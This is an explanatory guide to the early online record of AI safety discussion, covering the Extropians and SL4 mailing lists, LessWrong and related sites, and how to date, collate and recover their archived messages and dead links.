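# Mailing lists, forums, blogs and web archives as sources for the history of AI safety

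## What the early online record of AI safety consists of

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially harm that might come from machines more capable than the people who build them. In the 1990s and 2000s, the few people who took the question seriously mostly worked outside universities and had no journal of their own, so they held much of their discussion on mailing lists, and later on blogs and forums.

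Early writers on AI safety posted even their long works to mailing lists first. In April 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He posted the contents of a long text on "Friendly AI", his term for AI with benevolent goals, to a mailing list. He told readers that this was an "open commentary" version to circulate "in the community first", before the official launch. A decade later the Institute's representatives still named getting published as a goal, for prestige and contact with other intellectuals, when they spoke to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011).

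The vocabulary has changed since then, so a search for "AI safety" will miss much of what Yudkowsky wrote about friendliness. The phrase was already in use, however. Hibbard (2003) used it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to two mailing lists in which he argued that the way to ensure safety was through an AI's values and not its reflective thought.

### The venues in order

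Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began. "Rationality community" is the usual name for the people around the later venues.

| Venue | Began | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | 1991 | Mailing list of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped to transcend human limits |
| everything-list | January 1998 | Wei Dai's mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist |
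| Singularitarian list | April 1999 | Yudkowsky's members-only list for practical projects |
| SL4 | February 2000 | Mailing list on superintelligent AI, transhumanism and risks to human survival |
| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | Group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started |
| LessWrong | February 2009 | Community blog that Yudkowsky seeded with his Overcoming Bias posts |
| LessWrong Wiki | March 2009 | Reference pages for LessWrong's terms and debates |
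| LessWrong 2.0 | September 2017 (open beta) | The same forum on new software |
| EA Forum | By October 2017 | Forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources |
| Alignment Forum | 2018 | Companion site to LessWrong for technical research |

Two of these dates are uncertain. The EA Forum opened in October 2017 or earlier, since Yudkowsky cross-posted a book chapter there that month. The date for the Extropians list relies on the memory of Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, wrote of the list's "first five years", which would put its start in 1991. Three years later, in *Re: Nextropians*, he gave the start as "1991 or 1992".

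The Singularitarian list was founded out of dissatisfaction with the Extropians list. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), the message announcing it, Yudkowsky reported three complaints about the older list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His charter excluded debate about whether a future was desirable in principle, along with most philosophy and ethics, and sent such questions back to the Extropians. It also committed members to bringing about the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of intelligence beyond the human) "as fast as possible", and it expressed no caution about AI. The list belongs in the history of AI safety because it shows the early views of its founder, who later became one of the best-known people in the field warning about AI.

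SL4 followed less than a year later. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale for how startling an idea about future technology is. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that it was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. It favored advanced topics over the basics. This calls for caution in drawing conclusions from what is absent from the list. If few people on SL4 questioned a basic assumption, the moderation may be part of the reason.

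Overcoming Bias moved the discussion onto the open web, but many of the participants stayed the same. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, counts Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the prominent Extropians, and all four appear in an early list of the blog's contributors. The same opinion in two venues may therefore come from one person.

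The same text can also appear in two places. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog in late 2008 about how suddenly AI might overtake humanity, and five years later MIRI published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. LessWrong opened in beta without any of the old posts. Yudkowsky's essays were copied there afterwards, and some later went into a book edition. Readers' comments were copied too, so those under *the magnitude of his own folly* appear on both sites. A LessWrong page can therefore have a date from before the site existed.

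The early record also includes personal websites. Yudkowsky kept the Singularitarian charter on his site, and Hanson kept a selection of Extropians messages on his. These sites often hold the best copy of a text, but each depends on one person to maintain it.

### Wei Dai's writing, from 1994 on

One person's work can be scattered across many lists and sites, as is the case for Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to the Cypherpunks list from August 1994, starting with a message about trusted time stamping. Eric Hughes and Tim May had set up that list in the very early 1990s, according to its later welcome message, *Welcome to the Cypherpunks Distributed Remailer*, and its members included leading cryptographers. Dai started threads on the Extropians list from September 1997, ran everything-list from January 1998, posted to SL4 from May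 2002 and moved to LessWrong in April 2009. The timeline gives no dates for eight other pieces on his personal website.

The scatter of the record matters most to someone tracing a single idea. In August 2009 Dai published "Towards a New Decision Theory" on LessWrong, which introduced what became updateless decision theory. In that theory an agent picks in advance the best rule for acting on whatever it might observe, rather than revising its beliefs and then choosing. A reader who starts at LessWrong would miss Dai's earlier messages. In January 1999 he seems to have made the first proposal of what others later called UDASSA, a way of assigning probabilities to being one observer or another. In June 2002 he attacked a standard assumption about reasoning from one's own existence, in a message to both everything-list and the Extropians, and that August he sent everything-list "a framework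 for multiverse decision theory". The titles and dates alone do not prove that one idea led to the next, but a historian can use them to decide which messages to read before dating the theory's origin to 2009.

In March 2010 Dai told everything-list that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong. His message, *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010), gave his reasons: readers could vote on posts and comments, members held to fairly strict standards of clarity, and threaded comments made arguments easier to follow. He also reported that many people at the Singularity Institute had been following everything-list for years, which suggests that the two groups did not work entirely apart.

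The timeline needs checking. Its summary gives 1996 as the end of Dai's Cypherpunks period, but its entries continue until 26 November 1998. For mailing lists, it mainly records messages that opened a thread, and its compiler admits that this rule will probably miss substantive replies. The UDASSA proposal was a reply, and it is in the timeline because somebody already knew that it mattered. Other replies of equal interest may be missing.

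### Terms for handling a source

Historians have old names for most of the difficulties that such material raises, and the web has added a few.

A *primary source* is a text written at the time of events by someone who took part in them, such as Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, in which a former subscriber describes SL4 splitting off from the Extropians, was written later from memory, and the writer no longer knows how they found the Extropians list. The recollection is decent evidence of how members came to see their own history, but weak evidence for a date.

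*Provenance* is the series of people and systems through which a copy of a text reached the reader. In April 2000, Greg A (2000) replied to a message about a *Washington Post* article on the SL4 mailing list, which was then hosted on a service called ONElist. The copy of his reply on Dai's site has a footer from July 2013, so a program generated that page thirteen years after he wrote the reply, from files that had already been moved from their original host. Dai's site is a *mirror*, which is a copy of a site or archive at another address, often maintained by someone other than the original owner. Newer venues have mirrors too. For example, a third party's mirror preserves Tabarrok's EA Forum post with his name and the date, 3 June 2023.

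A *snapshot* is a copy of one web page that a web archive captured at a recorded moment. The earliest snapshot of Dai's page of speed tests for Crypto++, his cryptography software, dates from December 2006. *Content drift* is a change in a page's text while its address stays the same. Dai's page was updated for years, so its figures today differ from those a reader saw in 2006. *Link rot* occurs when a page moves or disappears and links to it stop working. For example, *Timeline of the rationality community* cites the catalogue of /ratanon/, a board for memes and gossip about rationalists on the website 8chan, and notes that the board disappeared when 8chan did.

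*Date bounds* are the earliest and latest dates at which an author could have written a text, given the evidence. The 2006 snapshot of the speed tests has a last-modified date of 23 July 2004, so that version existed by then, but the snapshot doesn't show when Dai first posted the page. Sometimes the text itself contains the bound. In Hanson's *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), a message from Finney is dated 7 September 1998, but according to its opening note, he had already sent it to the list on 21 July. Revised documents have wider bounds. A copy of Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) is dated 1 January 2000 and has a revision date of 19 April 2001. Any given sentence in it could have been written on either date or in between, and only an earlier copy would settle which.

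Collation, the word-by-word comparison of copies, can reveal changes made to an archive. On Dai's mirror, the Singularity Institute's bulletin for May 2004, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), gives web and email addresses under the domain that the Institute used after it became MIRI. Bill Hibbard kept his own copies of messages to SL4, and in those from Yudkowsky (2003) and Yudkowsky (2006) the addresses have the older domain, short for "Singularity Institute". Somebody probably replaced the old domain throughout when rebuilding the archive, but this is inferred from the comparison, and nobody seems to have documented the change. It doesn't visibly affect the argument of any message, but a reader who dated the bulletin by its addresses would place it years too late.

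### The questions to ask, in order

Six questions cover most of the problems with a source of this kind. They are best asked in a fixed order, because nobody can judge whether an author meant a sentence before establishing that the author wrote it. Yudkowsky's announcement of the Singularitarian list is short enough to examine with all six.

1. Is this copy complete? By the author's own account, no. Yudkowsky pasted the charter in from his website, noted that he had stripped out the formatting, and advised people to read the page instead.

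2. When did the author write it? The header gives 5 April 1999, and the charter inside gives 4 April as its date of publication. Yet the charter also has the list launching on "Sunday, March 11th". In 1999, 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday, and the covering message gives April for the launch. A chronology that relied on the charter alone would found the list a month early.

3. Is this the original wording? A second copy of Yudkowsky's message has the same slip, and its header gives the same moment in another time zone. The mistake is therefore probably his own and not a copyist's. Both copies sit on one website, however, so their agreement counts for less than a match with a subscriber's private copy would.

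4. Did the author mean it? Nothing in the announcement reads as a joke, and the rules are detailed enough to suggest real plans. But Yudkowsky called his concept of the list "only one opinion", and he signed off with a standing disclaimer: "I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

5. Who read it? He wrote for subscribers to the Extropians list and asked them to forward the message to any friend who would make a "highly valuable reader". That fixes the intended audience. It leaves open how many people opened the message or joined.

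6. What is missing? In this case, the conversation itself. Yudkowsky approved each member, and he asked members to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it "public". An invitation can stay on the open web for decades while the discussion that it led to stays in a few people's old mail.

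## Finding and testing the Extropians and SL4 list archives

Readers have to piece the Extropians list together from several archives, and even then the first five years are missing. SL4 is better preserved because its own site, sl4.org, hosted the messages. But someone seems to have altered the links in the copy that is easiest to reach today.

### The surviving copies

The last column below gives the latest year with evidence that each copy opened. Sites with an earlier year may still be up, but it is best to check them before citing them.

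| Copy | Who made it | What it covers | Last known to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians archive on lucifer.com | David McFadzean, who hosted the list | July 1996 to about 2003 | 2012 |
| Extropians mirror | Wei Dai | The files from lucifer.com | 2026 |
| Extropians copy on diyhpl.us | Unknown | Summer 1996 to at least October 2002 | 2026 |
| extropy-chat archive | The successor list's own server | About 2003 or 2004 to the present | 2026 |
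| sl4.org | SL4's own site | SL4 from 2000 | 2021 |
| Scrape of sl4.org | gwern, a pseudonymous writer | The site as of May 2011 | 2011 |
| SL4 mirror | Wei Dai | At least April 2000 to May 2004 | 2026 |

Dai built the Extropians mirror from files that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, downloaded from the lucifer.com archive in 2012. The copy on diyhpl.us probably comes from the same archive. Clements (2001), in *Re: Emulation vs. Simulation*, linked to an old message in a lucifer.com folder named for the fourth quarter of 1999, and the diyhpl.us copy has folders with the same names. If the two copies agree on a sentence, they therefore count as a single source for it.

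For years Google didn't show any of the messages on lucifer.com because the site's robots.txt, a file listing pages that search engines should skip, blocked indexing of the list. Dai noticed this in 2012, put his mirror on the file-hosting service GitHub, and said he would submit it to Google. Claims from before 2012 about who said something first are less reliable if they were based on a Google search, which would have missed every Extropians message on lucifer.com.

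### Where the public Extropians record begins

On 1 August 1996 Eugene Leitl asked whether a web archive of the complete former list existed. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, doubted that one would ever appear. The list had been private, and members needed a poster's permission to forward a message to anyone else. Whoever published the old messages would have to ask "a ton of people" for permission or take the blame for not asking.

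Freeman didn't know the reason for the rule. He had once asked, and someone who knew refused to tell him. The refusal mentioned AMIX, an online information exchange that had since closed, so he guessed that somebody had tried to sell the list's archives there, but he had no other evidence. He confirmed that a new public archive worked and quoted McFadzean's notice of it from 25 July. A day later More told Leitl that this archive was a couple of weeks old and that none existed for the list's first five years.

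In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom told the list that "the early days were not archived". Yudkowsky took him to mean that five years of posts no longer existed, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Later that day More replied that he had practically all of the list since it began, and that he believed at least a couple of other people did too. This is consistent with his 1996 statement that there was "no archive" if he meant no public one. So the early messages still existed in 1999 but were unpublished. Whether they exist now depends on what has happened to those private copies since.

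Muehlhauser's 2012 account puts the boundary in a different year. He wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions before 1998 private, and that publishing them would take permission from everyone involved. But Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the files when he mirrored them, and asked why Muehlhauser had called the earlier posts private.

The messages from 1996 support Dai. Freeman described the privacy rule as no longer in force, and More posted the new archive's address to the list. McFadzean (2002), in *ANNOUNCE*, wrote that the list's new bulletin board had a complete archive "from July 96 on". Muehlhauser seems to have described the rule correctly but got the year wrong. The public record begins in late July 1996, so a search that finds nothing earlier is no evidence about what Extropians were discussing in 1993.

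The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* is therefore right that no complete archive is available, but it goes too far in calling the missing part lost. Some writing from the private years is also available elsewhere. According to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, scans of all 17 issues of the movement's print magazine, *Extropy*, are online. Some scans have no searchable text, so a reader has to look through those issues by eye.

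Other texts from before July 1996 turn up in later messages. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen told the SL4 list that his paper on the Singularity was lost. Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to the list (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*). The paper is dated 20 April 1996, three months before the public Extropians archive starts. A reader who relied only on the header of Broderick's message would date Clemmensen's ideas almost six years too late.

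### The gap before extropy-chat

The old list ran into technical trouble, and its members rebuilt it on a new platform as extropy-chat. Adrian Tymes, who posted on both, described the change in comments under *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a LessWrong post about a tool for exploring the messages. By his estimate, the extropy-chat archive begins about a year and a half after Dai's mirror ends. He considers the two lists one and suggests that doubters compare the most frequent posters in each.

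It is harder to say exactly when the gap starts and ends. *#Extropy Chat* (Astralos, 2002), a notice on diyhpl.us, concerns an online chat on 26 October 2002, so that copy runs at least to that month. Dai described the files that Muehlhauser took from lucifer.com as running to 2003. If Dai's mirror stops around the start of 2003, Tymes's estimate would put the first extropy-chat messages in the middle of 2004. If they are earlier, either he overestimated the gap or Dai's mirror stops sooner than the diyhpl.us copy, which would then fill part of it. A historian can check this in a few minutes by opening the last folder of each old copy and the first folder of the new archive, which is worth doing before claiming that the Extropians lost interest in a subject in 2003.

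McFadzean's bulletin board may be the best place to look for the missing months. He had connected it to the list so that a message posted to either also went to the other. If that connection was still working in 2003 and a copy of the board survives, the missing messages should be on it. Some may also be in the archives of other lists, because people often sent one message to several lists.

The newer archive is easier to work with than the old one. Its monthly text files, such as *2011 June* (2011), include each message's identification code and the sender's time zone. The code, which pages from the old archive usually omit, lets a reader match two copies of a message even if their subject lines differ.

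### Attempts to save SL4 in 2011

By 2011 hardly anyone posted to SL4. On 13 March gwern proposed formally closing the list and got a mixed, muted response. He followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active, then unsubscribed. By his account, only spam arrived after his last email.

Some LessWrong users cared more about the archive than the list because they still linked to individual messages. One mentioned Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin's reports on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it.

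gwern wanted somebody to put all the emails into one compressed file for download and then turn off the mailing software. Another user asked why the pages couldn't simply stay on sl4.org, since they were plain files and didn't need a working list. gwern replied that the domain name alone would cost at least $8 a year. He was thinking as far ahead as 2070, and he expected the site to be gone by 2030 at the latest. He had already scraped the site himself and put the result on Dropbox, in a file dated 15 May 2011.

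Dai suggested importing the messages into Google Groups, which he thought would probably last. This required the raw emails in mailbox format, but his own collection only went back to 2002. gwern's scrape consisted of web pages, which Dai wanted to avoid converting back into emails. He had asked Yudkowsky for the raw archive a few years earlier but received no answer.

The Google Groups plan seems never to have been carried out, but Dai's SL4 mirror is online. Hypermail, a program that turns stored email into web pages, generated the mirror's pages in July 2013, so somebody probably had the raw messages by then or had reconstructed them.

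A convenient copy was still hard to find eight years later. Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay for the archive as a single file. One respondent downloaded the messages from sl4.org page by page and joined them into a 128 MiB file, which was full of stray formatting codes and crashed Firefox. Another suggested a script for converting the web pages back into a mailbox, a job Dai had hoped to avoid in 2011. The exchange shows that sl4.org was still up in August 2021.

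### A folder that runs from 1996 to 2036

The date on an email normally comes from the sender's computer, so if that computer's clock is wrong, the date in the archive is wrong too. For example, *Extropians*, the August 2000 index page in the diyhpl.us copy, lists 1,633 messages, the earliest dated 25 July 1996 and the latest 7 February 2036.

The 2036 date is impossible. The sender's clock had probably lost its setting, though nobody can confirm this from the index alone. One common system for setting computer clocks counts the seconds since the start of 1900 as a 32-bit number, which can go no higher than about 4.29 billion. The count reaches that limit at 06:28 UTC on 7 February 2036, less than three hours before the time on the message.

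The 1996 date is harder to judge, because McFadzean's notice about the new archive has the same date. The message could be misdated, or it could be a real message from the archive's first days that ended up in the wrong folder. A reader would have to open it and check what it is about.

The subject lines are a better guide to the folder as a whole. Three are for newsletters dated 11, 18 and 25 August 2000, and others mention that summer's Democratic convention and the submarine *Kursk*, which sank that August. The folder also contains replies to issues 213, 219 and 238 of the list's digest. If the list sent one digest a day from 1 January, those issues came out on 31 July, 6 August and 25 August.

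A recipient's saved copy can help date a single message, because it may include a time from a second computer. Hibbard saved a reply from Yudkowsky with a sending time of 00:14 on 10 May 2003. Hibbard's mail system apparently added the time above it, 06:33 on the same day. The reply therefore existed by that morning, even if Yudkowsky's clock was wrong.

These errors matter most to people who analyze the archive with software. A message dated 2036 would stand out on a chart of messages per year, but if a clock was wrong by only a year, the date would look plausible and the error would be hard to notice.

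### Two copies of the Friendly AI announcement

The diyhpl.us site has two copies of *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the April 2001 message in which Yudkowsky released the first version of his "Friendly AI" text. Hypermail generated one copy on 28 May 2001 and the other on 2 November 2002. Their sending times match to the second, and a word-by-word comparison found no differences.

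The May 2001 and November 2002 copies differ in layout. The earlier copy has Yudkowsky's long table of contents as a single block of text, while the later one puts most entries on their own lines, with indents to show which sections belong inside which. The later copy is probably closer to what subscribers received, even though the earlier one dates from less than six weeks after the message, so the date of a copy is a poor guide to its quality.

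In this case the section numbers make up for the lost layout. In an argument between several people, lost line breaks could do more harm. Email programs put a ">" at the start of each quoted line, and if software joins the lines, the end of a quotation becomes hard to see. Yudkowsky's outburst of June 1999, for example, begins by quoting Newstrom, and in a copy without line breaks, Yudkowsky could seem to be the one telling everyone that the early days were not archived.

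Both copies probably came from the same stored mail, so any change made to that mail before May 2001 would appear in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. This risk is small for a short announcement that nobody disputes, but for a quotation that could damage someone's reputation, it would be better to find a subscriber's own copy.

### An SL4 message with a link from the future

In March 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sent SL4 a draft section from a book about Novamente, the AI system he was developing. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) doubted that an AI that rewrites itself would stay friendly. It might make a small error about what counts as friendly and rewrite itself based on that error, and the errors could build up with each rewrite. He thought regular contact with friendly humans might be the only way to stop this drift, but admitted that it wasn't guaranteed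 to work.

On Dai's mirror, Goertzel's reference to Yudkowsky's *Creating a Friendly AI* links to a CFAI folder on intelligence.org, a domain the Singularity Institute wasn't using in 2002. The page dates from 17 July 2013, and the link probably changed in the same rebuilding of the archive that put the newer domain into the Institute's 2004 bulletin, so it isn't good evidence that the message is a forgery.

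Hibbard's saved messages show what the address should be. In May 2003 he sent a critique of the Institute's plans to SL4 and a second list, AGI. His copy of that message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), links to *Creating a Friendly AI* in the CFAI folder on singinst.org, the Institute's older domain. Yudkowsky's reply, written a few hours later, links to a page in the same folder. Both copies reached Hibbard through the AGI list, so they never passed through SL4's archive. The older domain also appears in his copy of *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), which came back to him through SL4 itself. Evidently the list delivered links as people wrote them, and they were changed afterwards.

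Goertzel's own message isn't among those Hibbard is known to have saved, so the original form of his link can only be inferred. The inference is strong because the folder name is the same and only the domain differs.

Hibbard's copies are less reliable as a record of the debate, because he took part in it and chose which messages to put on his site. One of them, from Yudkowsky on 29 May 2003, has dots at the beginning and end where Hibbard seems to have cut the text. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Institute of "contempt for the democratic process" and sent readers to the SL4 archive for the rest of the discussion. His copies are good evidence for an address, but the full archive is a better source for what each side argued.

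If somebody did rewrite the links throughout the mirror, several things follow:

- A newer domain in a link doesn't prove that a message is fake.
- A search of the mirror for "singinst.org" will miss messages that originally contained it.
- To find the page that Goertzel's readers saw in 2002, a reader has to put the old domain back before looking it up in a web archive.
- Anyone quoting a link from the mirror should say that it has probably changed.

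Somebody may have altered other parts of the archive too. There is no sign of this, but it would be easy to check against a copy from before 2013. gwern noted in 2011 that the Internet Archive had captured sl4.org up to February 2009, and his own scrape dates from May 2011. Either copy would show Goertzel's original link, and comparing a few dozen messages would reveal any wider changes.

### What Hanson's selection leaves out

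In 1998, Hanson organized a discussion about the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term "singularity". In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on the Extropians list. Hanson put 15 posts from that debate on his website, where they are much easier to find and read than in the list archive.

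Hanson was open about how he worked. Before the debate, he asked members to send him other people's posts that deserved inclusion (Hanson, 1998, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*). When it began, he told them that he was both the editor and a participant (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity discussion has begun*). He also wanted them to concentrate on a few central issues, because earlier conversations about the singularity had jumped between topics without getting far on any.

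The selection, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), reflects that aim. It has fifteen posts by eight people, and Hanson wrote four, more than anyone else. Yudkowsky and a member called den Otter wrote the two posts that opened the discussion, but the selection includes nothing by den Otter. In another thread, den Otter argued that creating superintelligence from humans would take broad cooperation and money, and did not trust organizations such as MIT "with my life". A historian looking for early distrust of the institutions developing advanced technology would want that post.

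The most serious omission is Yudkowsky's main argument. Max More had written that he expected human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky (1998) replied at length on 7 September in *Human AI to superhuman*. He described an AI's progress in terms of its computing power, how efficiently it used that power, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent AI could make its own code more efficient, which would free up computing power and raise its intelligence further. He expected progress to stall until the AI understood its own design, and then to quickly pass the human level. He conceded that an AI with little computing power to spare might stay at the human level for years, but for ten at most.

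None of this is in the selection. Hanson included only two posts by Yudkowsky, a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible and a defense of a passage about computer speeds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant the passage as an illustration, "not a technical argument", and in the same post referred readers to his earlier thread for the details. Someone who read only Hanson's page could easily conclude that Yudkowsky had no detailed argument.

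Hanson may have left the post out unintentionally. He had arranged for Vinge and the invited commenters to receive every Extropians message with "singularity" in the subject line. The subject of Yudkowsky's post was "Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)", so they wouldn't have received it that way. Replies in the thread a few days later, including one from Yudkowsky about neural networks on 10 September, did have the word in their subject lines. Hanson also included the parody, which mocks him along with everyone else, so he wasn't simply removing his critics.

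In November 1998 Chislenko announced that the selection had appeared in *Extropy Online*, the movement's web magazine. People who weren't on the list probably knew the debate only in that form. The page is still a good place to start, but its posts are out of order. One from 13 September comes after two from 16 September, so it helps to sort them by date before working out who was answering whom. Hanson directed readers to the list archive for the full discussion. It's best to read everything there from 6 to 20 September, because searching subject lines for "singularity" would miss Yudkowsky's post of 7 September.

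## Recovering pages whose links no longer work

Old messages and posts are full of dead links. Writers on the early lists often posted a few lines and linked to the full argument on a website, so a reader may have the message but not the text under discussion. Often that text has only moved, and someone who knows the site's earlier addresses has a good chance of finding it.

### How fast links fail

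The best-known recent figures on disappearing web pages come from the Pew Research Center, an American research organization. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of just under a million pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, had collected between 2013 and 2023. When they checked the pages in October 2023, a quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. The count is conservative because they treated a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine clear error codes or no valid code at all.

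In about two-thirds of these failures, the rest of the site still worked, so looking around the site is worth trying before turning to an archive.

Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, got a much worse result from a different sample. They took 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of snapshots, had first captured between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still led to a working page in 2023. Among the addresses that had stopped working, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and pages deeper in a site only 1.3 years. An essay is nearly always a deeper page, so its address may fail long before the site does. Neither team looked at forums or mailing lists separately, so both sets of figures are a rough guide to AI safety material.

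Many dead pages survive as snapshots. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam looked up Pew's addresses in the Wayback Machine, which had copies of roughly two in five of the dead pages from 2013, or about 15% of all the pages from that year. (His opening summary mistakenly describes the 15% as a share of the dead pages.) Coverage of the last three years appears almost complete because the Archive has since added recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample, so the 2013 figure is more realistic for a historian.

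### Pages that still open but have changed

Link rot usually produces an error message, but a reader may never notice content drift. In *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain measured both in links from *New York Times* articles. Their script found that 25% of links to specific pages on other sites were dead, including 72% of those from 1998.

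To measure drift, reviewers then read 4,500 of the pages that still opened, and 13% of them no longer had the information the article had cited. For example, a 2008 story linked to the official page of a New York City Council member, and the link later opened the page of whoever held the seat. If the sample is typical, about a third of all the links either no longer opened or no longer led to the cited information.

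Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, found drift in over 75% of the references they tested from scientific papers. Their figure is probably higher than that of Bowers and his coauthors largely because of their method. Their software compared the text of each live page with a snapshot from around the time of citation, so a page could count as changed even if the cited passage was still on it. Bowers and his coauthors better show how often a working link still supports a claim. The higher figure is a reason not to quote a live page as if it were the page that readers saw years ago.

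Personal websites, where early writers on AI safety put much of their work, also change owners and purposes. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026) surveyed computer scientists' homepages and found that 26% of those that opened redirected to another address. Of those redirects, 36.1% no longer led to a page about the scholar, which amounts to nearly one in ten of the homepages that opened. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) shows that this can happen to a whole domain. The address of a 2006 conference on hypertext later showed unrelated material, while the conference's own pages had moved elsewhere.

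### Where the main sites went

"Unconfirmed" in the last column means that there is no recent evidence either way.

| Material | Older address | Newer address | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | singinst.org, then singularity.org | intelligence.org | New site open; singinst.org unconfirmed |
| LessWrong posts | lesswrong.com, with /lw/ | Same domain, with /posts/ | Open |
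| LessWrong Wiki | wiki.lesswrong.com | old-wiki.lesswrong.com; LessWrong's present wiki | Old wiki open in February |
| Overcoming Bias | overcomingbias.com | Same domain, now on Substack | Open |
| SL4 wiki | sl4.org | None known | Unconfirmed |
| Arbital | arbital.com | LessWrong's present wiki | Text open on LessWrong; redirects unconfirmed |
| Future of Humanity Institute | fhi.ox.ac.uk | futureofhumanityinstitute.org | New site open in July; little left at the old one by November 2024 |

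The Singularity Institute moved from singinst.org to singularity.org, which it used only briefly, and then to intelligence.org. The Wayback Machine's first snapshot of singinst.org dates from 14 September 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Institute later acquired singularity.org, which *The Singularity Wars* calls its "cool new domain name". In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organization, took over the Institute's annual conference, and the Institute agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January while still using singularity.org, and MIRI opened the present site on 28 February with *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013). Links from those months may therefore point to singularity.org. For example, one LessWrong discussion of the new name links to the announcement there, and the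 same announcement is now on intelligence.org.

LessWrong's older addresses have /lw/ after the domain, followed by a short code and the words of the title. The site usually forwards them to the newer form. If that fails, the title in the dead address is normally enough to find the post. The old wiki is still online as a separate site, and LessWrong has imported many of its pages into the current site.

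Overcoming Bias kept its domain when Hanson moved it to Substack, a newsletter service, so a broken link to the blog probably has the right domain and an outdated path. Yudkowsky's posts are also available on LessWrong.

Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The project ended in 2017, after Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it. In 2025 the LessWrong team moved its public pages to LessWrong and promised, in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, to redirect the old links once Yudkowsky approved. LessWrong users can edit the imported pages, although the team set a higher bar for changes to the best ones. Anyone quoting a page as Arbital's should therefore check its edit history or compare it with the older mirror on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

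The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024. That day, a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry later noted that there was "not much still there" at the Oxford address. The quickest place to start with a dead link to one of the institute's reports is its memorial site, which links to a collection of its technical reports and to Internet Archive snapshots of the old website.

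### Six steps for finding a lost page

On LessWrong, Muehlhauser once posted a timeline of Yudkowsky's publications. A commenter said that many of its links didn't work, even through the web archive, and that he should link to the original singinst.org versions. The commenter gave, as an example, an archived copy of *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, an early work by Yudkowsky on AI that could improve itself. The first two steps below lead to that copy, and the others are for harder cases.

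The first step in recovering a page is to try its link in an ordinary browser. Some sites block automated requests, so a link checker may mark a page as dead when it still opens normally.

1. Rebuild the older address. When a site changes its domain, the part of the address after the domain often stays the same, as it did for the folder in Goertzel's SL4 message. The commenter's advice suggests that Muehlhauser's links had a newer domain. The Wayback Machine files its snapshots by address, so a search for an early page under intelligence.org can miss every snapshot from before 2013. The reader should put singinst.org back and leave the rest alone.

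2. Try the web archive under every domain the site has used. For the Institute that means singinst.org, singularity.org and intelligence.org. The commenter's copy is a snapshot of the index page in a folder called GISAI, the work's initials, and the number in its address gives the time of capture as 5 June 2002. If the archive has no copy of a particular page, start from a snapshot of the site's home page and follow the links from there. Garg and colleagues found that the Wayback Machine had kept visiting home pages for 14 years on average, against three for deeper pages. They also found that 11% of the addresses in their sample had no successful snapshot at all, so an entry in the archive's list may turn out to be a saved error message.

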